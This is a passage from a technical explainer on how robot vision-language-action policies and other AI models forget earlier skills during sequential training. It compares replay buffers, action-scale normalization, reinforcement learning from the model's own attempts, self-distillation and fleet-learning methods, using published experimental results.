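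The team then cut the buffer to 100 and 10 transitions per task, and ran the same tests on small policies with 15 to 26 million weights and no robot pretraining. These are the average NBT figures over the Spatial, Object and Goal suites:

| Policy | 10 transitions (0.2%) | 100 transitions (2%) | 1,000 transitions (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pi0 | 58.3 | 11.7 | 0.1 |
| GR00T | 74.7 | 18.4 | 1.6 |
| Small diffusion policy | 78.0 | 52.0 | 10.2 |
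| Small transformer (ResNet vision) | 71.0 | 46.3 | 26.2 |
| Small transformer (ViT vision) | 59.7 | 49.2 | 18.9 |

The large models' advantage is clearest with a 2 per cent replay buffer. With a 0.2 per cent buffer, every policy forgot most of what it had learned. Huihan Liu and colleagues write that VLAs often reach zero forgetting with as little as 2 per cent of the data, but their tables show zero forgetting only at 20 per cent. On LIBERO-Long with the 2 per cent buffer, Pi0 lost 22.9 points and GR00T lost 52.5.

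To isolate the effect of pretraining, they compared three versions of Pi0. One had the usual pretraining on images, text and robot data, another had only the image-and-text part, and the third started from random weights. With the 20 per cent buffer, none of the three forgot much, but they differed in how well they learned. Average success was 86.3 per cent with full pretraining, 89.9 with images and text alone, and 65.5 from scratch. Full pretraining reduced forgetting mainly when the buffer was small.

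Model size also seems to matter. Among versions of Pi0 trained from scratch, the smallest had an NBT of 11.0 and the largest had −5.2. Some of the difference between VLAs and small policies may therefore come from VLAs having more weights.

### Lost skills that come back quickly

A policy that fails at an old task may still retain much of what the task requires. Huihan Liu and colleagues tested this by taking the image-and-language part of Pi0 after it had learned one further task, then retraining on the old task. Pi0 regained its earlier peak in 6 to 11 per cent of the steps it had originally needed. One of the small transformers needed between 33 and 187 per cent, depending on the task suite.

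Pi0 was already pretrained when it first learned the task, so pretraining alone can't explain why relearning was faster. Training on other LIBERO tasks in between may have helped a little. The retraining used the old task's entire dataset, so a company could restore a skill quickly this way only if it had kept its demonstrations. The company would also have to check that the retraining had not worsened performance on the newer task.

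To find where in Pi0 the forgetting happened, the team also combined components saved before and after training on a new task. Swapping in the newer image-and-language part hurt performance on the old task more than swapping in the newer action head.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, found a different pattern in a world action model, a policy that predicts future camera images as well as movements. After sequential fine-tuning, the model still produced plausible videos of old tasks. But when they gave it real images from an old task and ran the actions it predicted, success fell to 8 per cent of its original level after one new task. Plausible predicted videos are therefore poor evidence that a robot can still perform the tasks they show.

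### Ten tasks on real robot arms

Zhu and colleagues tested replay on a pair of six-joint arms with four cameras. They started from π0.5, a later Physical Intelligence model with about 2.7 billion weights, and trained all of them. Five tasks used one arm: stacking bowls, hanging up a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box. Five used both arms, including putting bread in a pot and folding a T-shirt. The team collected 500 recordings for each single-arm task and 300 for each two-arm task.

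The table shows the average score over all five tasks at the end of training, out of 100.

| Training | Single-arm tasks | Two-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A separate policy for each task | 86.9 | 88.0 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 31.4 | 38.3 |
| Replay | 97.2 | 97.2 |
| Joint training, also 24,000 steps | 82.6 | 83.2 |

After sequential fine-tuning on the single-arm tasks, the robot scored 0 at hanging up the cup and 20 at stacking bowls. With replay, it scored 95 and 100. Backward transfer on the single-arm tasks was −81.0 without replay and +1.5 with it, and on the two-arm tasks it was −68.6 and +1.9.

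These scores give partial credit. Pressing the button, for example, has three stages: lining up with it, coming within 3 centimetres and pressing it. A robot that always lined up correctly but never got closer would score 33.3. The scores after sequential fine-tuning may therefore overstate how often the robot could still finish a job. The replay scores can overstate this only slightly, because a robot must complete nearly every stage to average 97.2.

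Surprisingly, replay beat joint training, which had all the data throughout. On the single-arm tasks, almost the entire gap comes from the button task, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay scored 100. The other four tasks averaged 94.9 with joint training and 96.5 with replay. But replay scored higher on all five two-arm tasks. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tasks interfere with one another when a policy learns them all at once, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

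The study used a single training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, so we don't know how much the results would vary between runs. This uncertainty matters for replay's 14-point lead over joint training, but much less for the 66-point gap between replay and sequential fine-tuning. In the Info-VLA experiments, by contrast, joint training finished far ahead of replay, though the replay buffer held only one demonstration per task.

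#### Buffer size and replay frequency

Zhu and colleagues also varied the size of the buffer. BWT was +1.50 at 20 per cent of one task's recordings and +0.25 at 2 per cent, but fell to −8.95 at 0.2 per cent. At that smallest size, their formula keeps one recording per task for a task with 500 recordings.

Replay frequency had a larger effect. BWT was −21.1 when 5 per cent of batches came from the buffer, −8.75 at 10 per cent and +1.50 at 20 per cent. At 50 per cent it reached +8.68, but the robot learned new tasks less well. More frequent replay also makes updates longer if the 4,000 new-task steps are preserved. Drawing half the batches from the buffer then doubles an update to 8,000 steps.

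#### Mixing one-arm and two-arm tasks

In the hardest test, the robot learned all ten tasks in a row, alternating between one arm and two. The usual 20 per cent replay was no longer enough, and two-arm skills deteriorated badly whenever the robot learned a single-arm task. In single-arm recordings the other arm doesn't move, so training on them teaches the policy to keep that arm still.

The team raised the replay frequency to 30 per cent and drew two-arm examples twice as often as single-arm ones. With these settings, final backward transfer (BWT) was −2.7. They chose the settings after seeing what went wrong on this same mix of tasks, so another robot or set of tasks may need different ones.

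### Keeping the action scale fixed

Replay can still fail if the numbers that stand for movements change their meaning between updates. A VLA usually predicts movements on a scale of roughly −1 to 1, and software converts them into physical commands. The conversion that Zhu and colleagues used works separately for each joint:

scaled action = 2 × (action − low) / (high − low) − 1

Here low and high are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that joint's movements in some reference data. Suppose they are −10 and 10 degrees for the first task. A 5-degree turn then becomes 0.5. If the second task has a range of −20 to 20 degrees and the developers switch to its scale, the same turn becomes 0.25. A policy that still outputs 0.5 will now turn the joint by 10 degrees, twice as far as before, even though its weights haven't changed.

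Zhu and colleagues compared three strategies: using each task's own scale, using the first task's scale throughout, and training with each task's own scale but running the robot with the first task's. Using the first task's scale throughout worked best. *FAN* (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, added two more strategies and repeated the tests with the tasks in a different order. All runs used replay, and each score averages ten attempts per task.

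| Scale | Single-arm, original order | Single-arm, new order | Two-arm, original order | Two-arm, new order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| First task's throughout | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Own in training, first task's in use | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| Recalculated at every update | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
| Foresight Action Normalization (FAN) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

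The first task's scale worked well in the original study partly because that task happened to involve a wide range of movement. In the new single-arm order, the first task was pressing a button, which needs only small movements. On the scale set by that task, ordinary movements in later tasks became very large numbers, and the policy learned those tasks badly.

FAN sets the scale before the robot learns any tasks. An operator makes eight short recordings while steering the robot through general movements, such as reaching, grasping, pushing and rotating, across the range it will probably need. The developers calculate the percentiles from these recordings once and use them for all later training, replay and operation. Making the range 2.5 times as wide cut the final scores by about 24 points, because it shrank small but important differences between movements too much.

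Eight recordings are an easy precaution. The calibration used none of the task objects or instructions, but the same group had already worked with these ten tasks. A team that doesn't know its future tasks may guess the range less well. Nobody has yet tested FAN on another robot.

### What a small buffer leaves out

Average forgetting scores can hide a few old tasks that fail badly. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) taught a real robot arm to put an orange on a cutting board, then to move sliced fruit to a plate, then to put an orange in a bowl. They started from π0.5 and kept 100 single moments from each task for replay. Success on the cutting-board task fell from 90 per cent to 75 per cent after the second task and 20 per cent after the third. In 12 of the 20 final trials, the robot moved the orange towards the bowl, although the instruction still named the cutting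 board.

The same thing happened in simulation. One policy learned to put a bowl on a stove, then learned to put it on a cabinet. Afterwards, when told to put the bowl on the stove, the policy put it on the cabinet in 47 of 50 trials, and in 49 of 50 after a second training run. Replaying the stored examples twice as often didn't solve the problem.

Chen and colleagues explain why by comparing two policies that behave identically on the new data and on every stored moment, but differently in other situations under the old instruction. Both have the same training loss, so the loss does not favour the one that still does the old task. Repeating the stored moments more often keeps the losses equal. The policy may still generalise correctly from the stored moments to the rest of the task, but the loss does not ensure it. In the stove example, the policy's outputs changed 22 times as much at moments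 missing from the buffer as at stored ones in one run, and 68 times as much in the other.

Their remedy, Cross-Instruction Anchoring (XIA), adds training examples without storing more old data. Before each update, they freeze a copy of the policy. During training, they give the copy images from the new task with an old instruction, and train the new policy to match the copy's output. On the real arm, this raised the final average over the three tasks from 60.0 to 91.7 per cent. Across three LIBERO suites and three models, the average gain ranged from 6.5 to 20.1 points. In a simulated kitchen, XIA helped less than on the real arm, raising the average from 23.6 to 32.0 per cent. The copy's output can be wrong, especially if the new scene lacks the objects that the old instruction mentions.

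EWC helped more when added to replay than on its own. In the same experiments, adding it to replay raised one model's final LIBERO average from 52.7 to 65.9 per cent, though XIA reached 71.5 per cent.

#### Choosing the recordings

Another approach is to choose the stored examples more carefully. Du, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Anchors for Continual Robot Learning*, found that a few pairs of tasks caused most of the forgetting on LIBERO-Goal. A small policy that could put cream cheese in a bowl got much worse at it after learning to put the bowl on a plate, and started grabbing the bowl instead of the cream cheese. The worst five of the 80 task pairs lowered success by 20 points on average, while the other 75 had almost no effect on average.

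These conflicts arise when the policy has similar internal representations of two situations that require different actions. Du and colleagues look for new examples whose representations resemble those of old ones but for which the current policy predicts the wrong action. They retrieve the most similar old examples, which they call memory anchors, and reserve part of the buffer for them. With a buffer of 1 per cent of the old data, this lowered π0.5's NBT from 45 to 35 points. When they excluded the best tenth of the anchors from a randomly filled buffer of 1,000 moments, NBT rose from 12 to 35.

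They also tested the idea on a real robot arm with three similar jars. One lid turned anticlockwise, one turned clockwise and one lifted straight off. A random buffer large enough to preserve the first skill kept the robot from learning the second properly. Adding anchors raised overall success to 1.7 times that of random selection. *PHASER* (2026) describes a similar method that divides recordings into phases of movement and favours old phases that look like the new task but need different actions.

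Replaying too narrow a selection of old data is risky, however. In *RECALL* (2026), Karli and Fitzgerald trained a policy on recordings of how to recover from its failures, mixed with different selections of old data. Replaying all the data from LIBERO-10 kept success on the other tasks at 90.0 per cent. Replaying only the data related to the corrected tasks lowered it to 83.6 per cent, and adding EWC did not reliably make up the difference. Du and colleagues avoided this problem by filling most of the buffer at random. A maker correcting one fault should also fill most of the buffer this way, because the update can damage unrelated skills.

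### Do pretrained models resist forgetting?

Two studies of forgetting in pretrained VLAs describe it differently, but their measurements mostly agree. Without replay, Pi0 and GR00T lost between 56 and 76 points in simulation, and π0.5 lost 69 and 81 points on the real arms. With replay, the losses nearly disappeared in both studies. Huihan Liu and colleagues call pretrained VLAs surprisingly resistant to forgetting, but they are comparing large models with small ones when both have replay. Zhu and colleagues report severe forgetting, worse than in earlier simulated tests. The simulated figures are NBT and the real ones are BWT with partial credit, so the remaining difference is little evidence of whether real robots forget more.

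Other teams got similar results on other robots. Fang and colleagues taught an arm with a 20-joint hand to make sandwiches with five different fillings. By the end of training, the arm completed 28.5 per cent of the steps with sequential fine-tuning and 91.8 per cent with replay of 20 recordings per task. *RIFAR* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Franka arm learning three tasks had an NBT of 38.4 with sequential fine-tuning and 2.8 with replay of 50 recordings per task.

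The evidence is more mixed on whether pretraining protects a model when the buffer is very small. With 1,000 stored moments in total, Du and colleagues measured an NBT of 12 for π0.5 and 5 for a small diffusion policy trained from scratch. With a 1 per cent buffer, the figures were 45 and 18. Huihan Liu and colleagues found the reverse, but with different models and a separate allowance for each task. Du and colleagues' figures are also raw NBT, which penalises better learners. A maker cannot safely assume that a pretrained model needs less old data.

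#### The case against simulated tests

Zhu and colleagues argue that simulated tests such as LIBERO underestimate forgetting because their tasks are too alike. But similar tasks can be harder for a model to distinguish, as the jars and the orange show, and sequential fine-tuning fails about as badly in LIBERO as on real robots. LIBERO does use only one type of arm, however, so tests on it could not have revealed the damage from alternating between one-arm and two-arm tasks.

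They also note that pretraining data may already include the test tasks, in which case good retention could come from earlier practice. This can't explain all the results, because Pi0 also forgot almost nothing with a 20 per cent buffer when it had no robot pretraining or was trained from scratch. Earlier practice might still explain part of the fully pretrained model's advantage with smaller buffers.

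The best-supported criticism concerns the action scale. According to Zhu and colleagues, earlier studies calculated it from all the tasks, including ones the robot had not yet learned. A deployed robot's makers don't have that information, and the FAN experiments show that a bad choice of scale can lower scores by 50 points even with replay. Published LIBERO scores may therefore somewhat overstate how well updates work in practice. Nobody has rerun those tests with a scale set before the later tasks are known, so how much the scores would drop is unknown.

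### What a maker has to keep

Replay requires old data, which many teams don't have. Fang and colleagues point out that developers often receive only a policy's weights, without the demonstrations used to train it. These developers can make their own recordings from then on, but replaying them protects only the skills they show.

Where the data exist, storage is manageable at the scale of these experiments. The 4,000 recordings by Zhu and colleagues take up 35 gigabytes, or about 9 megabytes each, so a buffer of 100 needs less than 1 gigabyte. However, their buffer only listed the selected recordings, which the software read from the full dataset on disk. Keeping the full dataset also lets a maker change the selection later, which the memory-anchor method requires.

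A few recordings per task help a lot. On LIBERO-Goal, Lin and colleagues measured an NBT of 15.8 with three recordings per task, 4.9 with ten and 4.6 with fifty. Fang and colleagues found no further improvement beyond 20 recordings on LIBERO-Spatial.

World action models can reduce the amount of old training data that must be stored, because they can generate imitations of it. Fang and colleagues had their model produce videos and actions for each old task from its instruction alone. A second AI model cut each video where the task was complete, and a filter removed videos whose actions didn't match the images. Replaying the rest gave a final LIBERO average of 92.7 per cent, compared with 94.6 for real recordings and 70.4 for unfiltered generated data. On the sandwich tasks, generated data scored 89.5 and real data 91.8. Lin and colleagues kept the opening moments of 20 recordings per task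 and had the model generate the rest of each, which cut the stored data to about 5 per cent of what 50 full recordings need. Both methods require a model that can generate video, so they don't work for an ordinary VLA such as Pi0.

A company may find it harder to get permission to keep recordings than to find space for them. A robot working in a home films the people who live there, and they may agree to an update that fixes a fault without agreeing to let the company store the footage for every later update. If they withdraw consent, the company can delete the recordings from the buffer, but later training no longer protects skills that appeared only in those recordings. Deleting the recordings also doesn't change weights already trained on them. Generated replay doesn't necessarily solve the privacy problem, because a model trained on footage of someone's kitchen may produce videos that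 resemble it.

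## Learning from the model's own attempts after deployment

Hu and colleagues trained a large VLA on five tasks in turn, and it forgot almost nothing, even though they used no replay buffer of old data and no penalty on weight changes. They used on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the policy practised each task and learned from its own successes and failures rather than from demonstrations. A deployed robot or agent already makes attempts all day, so its makers could in principle train it on them.

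### One update, step by step

Hu and colleagues used an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An update works like this:

1. The current policy attempts the same task eight times. Its actions are partly random, so the attempts differ.
2. Each attempt earns a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails.
3. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage.
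4. Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. Once an action has become 28 per cent more likely or 20 per cent less likely than before, the update stops pushing it further.
5. The updated policy makes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of 1.73, and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group.

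Behaviour cloning changes the weights in a different direction. For a situation s and an action a, write ∇ log π(a | s) for the direction in which the weights must move to make that action more likely. The two methods then follow these averages:

- Copying demonstrations: the average of ∇ log π(a | s) over the demonstrator's actions
- Reinforcement learning: the average of A(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) over the policy's own actions, where A is the advantage

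Imitating demonstrations makes every demonstrated action more likely, even one the policy would almost never have chosen. Reinforcement learning can directly reward only actions the policy has just tried. An action with a one-in-a-million probability is rarely tried, so training raises its probability slowly, if at all.

### Why practice keeps a policy close to its starting point

Suppose a robot can pick up a mug by the handle, the rim or the body, but the mug slips when held by the body. The recorded demonstrations all use the rim. The invented figures below compare two updated policies that both succeed 96 per cent of the time.

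| Policy | Handle | Rim | Body | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 30% | 10% | 60% | – | – |
| After practice | 72% | 24% | 4% | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| After copying | 1% | 95% | 4% | 2.42 | 2.00 |

Practice doesn't shift the model toward the rim, because successful grips on the rim and the handle earn the same reward. In this idealised case, the model still grips the handle three times as often as the rim, whereas copying nearly eliminates one of these successful grips.

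The last two columns show the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)]

It is zero when p and q are identical, and swapping them generally changes the result.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that this closeness is why reinforcement learning forgets less. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions and tool use, and a VLA on picking up a can in simulation. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning had left older abilities (for the VLA, opening and closing drawers) almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had damaged them.

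To find out what predicts forgetting, they used a network small enough to train to completion many times. It had to tell even digits from odd ones, and naming any even digit counted as correct for an even image. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL(old‖new), measured only on the new task, explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Changes in internal representations explained 52 to 55 per cent, and weight changes scaled by the Fisher matrix, which is close to what EWC penalises, explained 58 per cent.

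Two further tests suggest that the algorithm matters less than the outputs it trains the model to produce. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct labels closest to the old policy's answers. Supervised training on the outputs of a model already trained by reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. Training on failures wasn't essential for retaining old abilities. On the science questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers preserved those abilities about as well as GRPO, while a method that used correct and incorrect answers from elsewhere caused about as much forgetting as supervised training.

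#### Which KL divergence?

Later papers describe this finding inconsistently. Shenfeld and colleagues' best predictor was KL(old‖new), which they call "forward". KL(new‖old), which they call "reverse", explained 93 per cent of the variation. Their theorem shows that, under simplifying assumptions, reinforcement learning converges on the successful policy with the smallest reverse KL. It therefore doesn't fully explain why forward KL was the best predictor, although the two measures were almost equally good in the small network.

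Hu and colleagues cite the forward result but write it as KL(new‖old). The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses "forward" and "reverse" for a different comparison, between the model and a target policy. Writing out the order of the two distributions is safer than relying on either name.

The measure is practical because it needs only the old weights and data from the new task. But it predicts forgetting less accurately in large models, with a fit of 71 per cent for the language models compared with 96 per cent for the small network. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL(old‖new) and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets. A straight-line fit would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. A larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting, so a low value can't replace tests of the old skills.

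### Eight methods on the same robot tasks

Hu and colleagues ran the broadest test of this idea on robot policies. They first used supervised training to give OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with 7 billion weights, some ability at the tasks. They then trained it on its own attempts at five tasks from each of three LIBERO suites, one task at a time. The model made 10,240 attempts at each task, or 5,120 at each LIBERO-Long task.

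The table gives the final average success rate and the negative backward transfer (NBT), both averaged over three runs. NBT here counts only the performance loss that remains at the end of the sequence.

| Method | Spatial, final | Spatial, NBT | Object, final | Object, NBT | Long, final | Long, NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before practice | 56.9 | – | 55.6 | – | 83.0 | – |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 81.2 | 0.3 | 93.2 | 1.0 | 89.8 | −2.4 |
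| EWC | 66.1 | 0.7 | 82.6 | 0.1 | 86.6 | 0.8 |
| Replay of demonstrations | 80.2 | 0.6 | 88.8 | 4.5 | 88.8 | −0.2 |
| Dark experience replay | 73.4 | 4.7 | 89.1 | 0.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| Separate module per task | 79.6 | 0.0 | 92.4 | 0.0 | 88.4 | 0.0 |
| SLCA | 69.9 | −0.6 | 84.1 | −1.6 | 86.9 | −1.3 |
| RETAIN | 66.0 | 2.9 | 76.6 | 0.8 | 86.2 | 1.6 |
| Joint training | 85.8 | – | 95.7 | – | 90.5 | – |

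Dark experience replay stores the old policy's attempts and trains the new policy to reproduce the old policy's outputs on them. SLCA uses a lower learning rate for the part of the model that processes images and language than for the part that produces actions.

Sequential fine-tuning, normally the lower bound, outperformed every method designed to prevent forgetting. It caused almost no forgetting, so those methods mostly just limited learning. On LIBERO-Spatial, sequential fine-tuning improved the starting policy by 24 points, while EWC improved it by 9. Joint training still performed slightly better than sequential fine-tuning, but in the three settings with the widest gaps, doubling the training on the weakest task closed them.

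The policy also got better at tasks it never practised. On five other LIBERO-Spatial tasks, its success rate rose from 51.5 to 57.1 per cent, compared with 51.2 after joint training. On LIBERO-Object, joint training improved performance on the unpractised tasks slightly more.

These results held when the team moved the camera or the robot's base, changed the lighting or reordered the tasks. They also held for two other VLAs in two other simulators. NBT never exceeded 1.6 in these tests. Retention also stayed high in a sequence of 30 tasks drawn from the three suites. Low forgetting did not guarantee a useful robot, though. Pi0 improved only from 18.9 to 29.5 per cent when practising in a simulated kitchen.

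### What happens without each ingredient

Hu and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time on LIBERO-Spatial. The first column below is calculated from their final averages and NBT scores.

| Version | Right after learning each task | Final average | NBT | Unpractised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4 | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Supervised training on demonstrations | 92.9 | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
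| No LoRA | 40.0 | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Policy with 12 million weights | 22.2 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

With supervised training, the model learned each task better than with reinforcement learning, but then forgot nearly all of it. This is the clearest evidence that the source of the training examples matters.

The other two versions failed differently, doing worse on average on a task they had just practised than the starting policies, which succeeded 56.9 and 66.8 per cent of the time. Training had damaged the policies before any forgetting between tasks. The small policy's fairly low NBT is therefore weak evidence of retention.

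#### What LoRA changes

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers. After training, developers can add BA to W₀ permanently, and the policy then runs as fast as before.

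Raising LoRA's rank from 32 to 512 hardly affected forgetting, with an NBT of 0.6. At rank 512, LoRA changed the average layer in about 303 independent directions, close to the 325 of full fine-tuning, which had an NBT of 40.9. These results are evidence against the usual explanation for LoRA's protection against forgetting, which is that a low rank limits how many ways the update can change each layer.

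Hu and colleagues point instead to how unevenly full fine-tuning changed the layers. The number of directions in each layer's update varied about five times as much between layers as with rank-512 LoRA, so some layers may have changed drastically. Their figures also fit the simpler explanation that the full update was larger overall, about ten times as large as the LoRA update by one measure. The team used the same learning rate and other training settings for both methods, and that learning rate may have suited LoRA better.

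Merged LoRA modules gave little protection against forgetting in the CLARE experiments, which used supervised training, so LoRA does not prevent forgetting in general. It may work so well here because reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store. A success label carries at most one bit, so 51,200 attempts provide at most 6.4 kilobytes, while the rank-32 modules have about 100 million weights. A demonstration contains far more information because it specifies every movement.

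#### Overlap with what the model already knows

To explain the effect of the large model, Hu and colleagues measured how much the new task's gradient g falls on weights that matter to earlier training:

overlap = g′Fg / g′g

F is the diagonal Fisher matrix used in EWC, scaled so that its largest entry is 1. If two weights have sensitivities of 1 and 0.01, a gradient of (1, 1) gives an overlap of about 0.5. A gradient of (0.1, 1), which falls mostly on the less sensitive weight, gives 0.02.

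The overlap was 0.02 for the large VLA and 0.16 for the small policy. The large model has billions of weights, so a new task's gradient may be less likely to fall on the sensitive ones. The comparison is rough because the team scaled each model's sensitivities by that model's own maximum. The small policy also lacked the large one's pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show whether size or pretraining caused the difference.

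### When success is rare

Reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from, and Hu and colleagues chose tasks with starting success rates that were not close to 0 or 100 per cent. At a success rate of 56.9 per cent, about 99 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain both a success and a failure, assuming the attempts are independent. At 1 per cent, only 8 per cent of groups do. At 0.1 per cent, only about 10 of the 1,280 groups in 10,240 attempts would contain the mix of outcomes the policy needs to learn.

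That many attempts at one task would also keep a real robot busy for a week without a break, if each took a minute including putting the objects back. A simulator can reset the scene and check for success automatically, but even in simulation the whole study took about 3,600 GPU-days.

The tasks were also similar. In every LIBERO-Spatial task, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the bowl's starting position changes, so practising one task also practises much of the skill used in the others. This similarity can't explain the difference from supervised training, which made the model forget the same tasks. But the results don't show how well reinforcement learning would work for skills that conflict, such as opening jars whose lids turn in opposite directions.

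Reinforcement learning has one benefit when a rule changes. In the relocated linen room example, trips to the old floor stop earning a reward, so training can weaken the old habit instead of protecting it. This works only if the robot sometimes tries the new floor. If all eight attempts go to the old one, they all fail, their advantages are zero and the model does not change, so someone has to show the robot the new route.

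### Self-distillation: practice guided by demonstrations

Demonstrations can teach a model something it would never find by itself, but training it to copy them directly brings back the forgetting. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to learn from demonstrations while still training on the model's own attempts.

One language model serves as both student and teacher. The student receives a question and writes an answer. The teacher receives the same question along with an expert's answer, and calculates how likely each possible next word is at every point in the student's answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After training, the student answers questions without being given an expert's answer.

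The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists other options, such as freezing the teacher or updating it at intervals.

The teacher is useful because seeing an example improves its answers without changing its general behaviour much. In a test of choosing the right software tool, the model succeeded 42 per cent of the time on its own and 100 per cent when shown an expert's answer to the same question. The teacher's outputs were also closer to the original model's than those of a model trained by direct copying, with a KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26.

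In the main test, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to answer science questions, use tools and reason about medicine, in turn. It kept its earlier skills when trained with self-distillation, but with supervised fine-tuning each skill deteriorated soon after training moved on to the next.

Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model facts about natural disasters in 2025, which its original training data did not cover. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

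| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Supervised training on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| Frozen model given the right article | 91 | 100 |

The last row shows retrieval under ideal conditions, because the software always supplied the correct article. A real search would sometimes miss it.

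Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its input. On the science questions, it did worse than supervised fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but better by 4 points at 7 billion and 7 points at 14 billion. The student model sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text" even though it had been given no text. Ignoring the first few words of each answer during training mostly fixed this.

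Some forgetting also remained. *iSDFT* (2026) notes that plain self-distillation pulls the student all the way to the teacher's output, which favours learning over retention. These tests all used language models. A robot version would need a VLA that can follow a demonstration given as extra input, which retrieval for robots also relies on.

### Robots that learn from use and correction

Physical Intelligence has trained real robots on their own experience, using a method called RECAP. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how it works on a pair of six-joint arms with three cameras:

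1. The robot attempts a task, and people record whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, the value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success.
3. The software labels each action as positive or negative, depending on whether the attempt then went sufficiently well compared with the prediction. If the value function predicted 100 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 30, the robot is 20 steps ahead.
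4. The policy trains on all the actions with their labels as an extra text input. In use, the software always gives it the label "Advantage: positive".

The labels let the policy learn from failed attempts without learning to repeat them. The software marks every human correction as positive, on the assumption that operators make good corrections. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes but less useful for improving subtle qualities such as speed, partly because the robot's movement is disrupted when an operator takes over.

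RECAP reuses demonstrations and attempts by earlier policies, so it is not purely on-policy. Purely on-policy methods are harder to apply to models like π∗0.6 because the way these models generate movements makes the exact probability of an action hard to calculate. Each round of RECAP starts from the pretrained model instead of the latest policy, which Amin and colleagues found useful for avoiding drift. This prevents damage from building up in the weights from round to round, but the developers have to keep all the data for the task.

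RECAP more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, varied laundry and espresso making. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. These results are strong for reliability, but they provide less evidence about forgetting because the team trained a separate specialist model for each task.

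*Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) adapts RECAP to humanoid robots for shops. *Learning While Deploying* (2026) takes a related approach, using attempts and corrections from 16 two-armed robots to train a single policy for eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The policy's average success rate reached 95 per cent.

#### Learning without further corrections

Corrections take operators' time, which becomes a problem as fleets grow. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that needs corrections only at the start. Up to 96 robots then attempt a task, and the method trains the model to copy the actions from their successful attempts.

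Failures determine which successes the policy trains on most. For each failed attempt, the software takes up to three seconds of camera images and joint positions from just before the end. It then searches the successful attempts for similar moments and trains the policy more often on the closest matches, usually ten. If one robot drops a phone while packing it, the policy trains more on how other robots handled the same moment. As in RARA, the search happens only during training.

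The model's success rate at packing phones rose from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent after it learned from 96 robots. Failures fell from 25 to 2 in sets of 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. Across five tasks, final success rates ranged from 93.3 to 99.2 per cent. People still had to label every outcome and reset every scene. Faults interrupted some part of the 96-robot run every 22 minutes on average, although they took up only 1.3 per cent of total robot time.

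### Software updated within hours

Software agents can collect experience much faster than robots. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains some of its models on how customers respond to them. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how Cursor trains Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day.

In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and showing nothing 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

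0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25 per cent. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If that increase is relative to the old rate, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and most of the benefit came from showing fewer unwanted ones.

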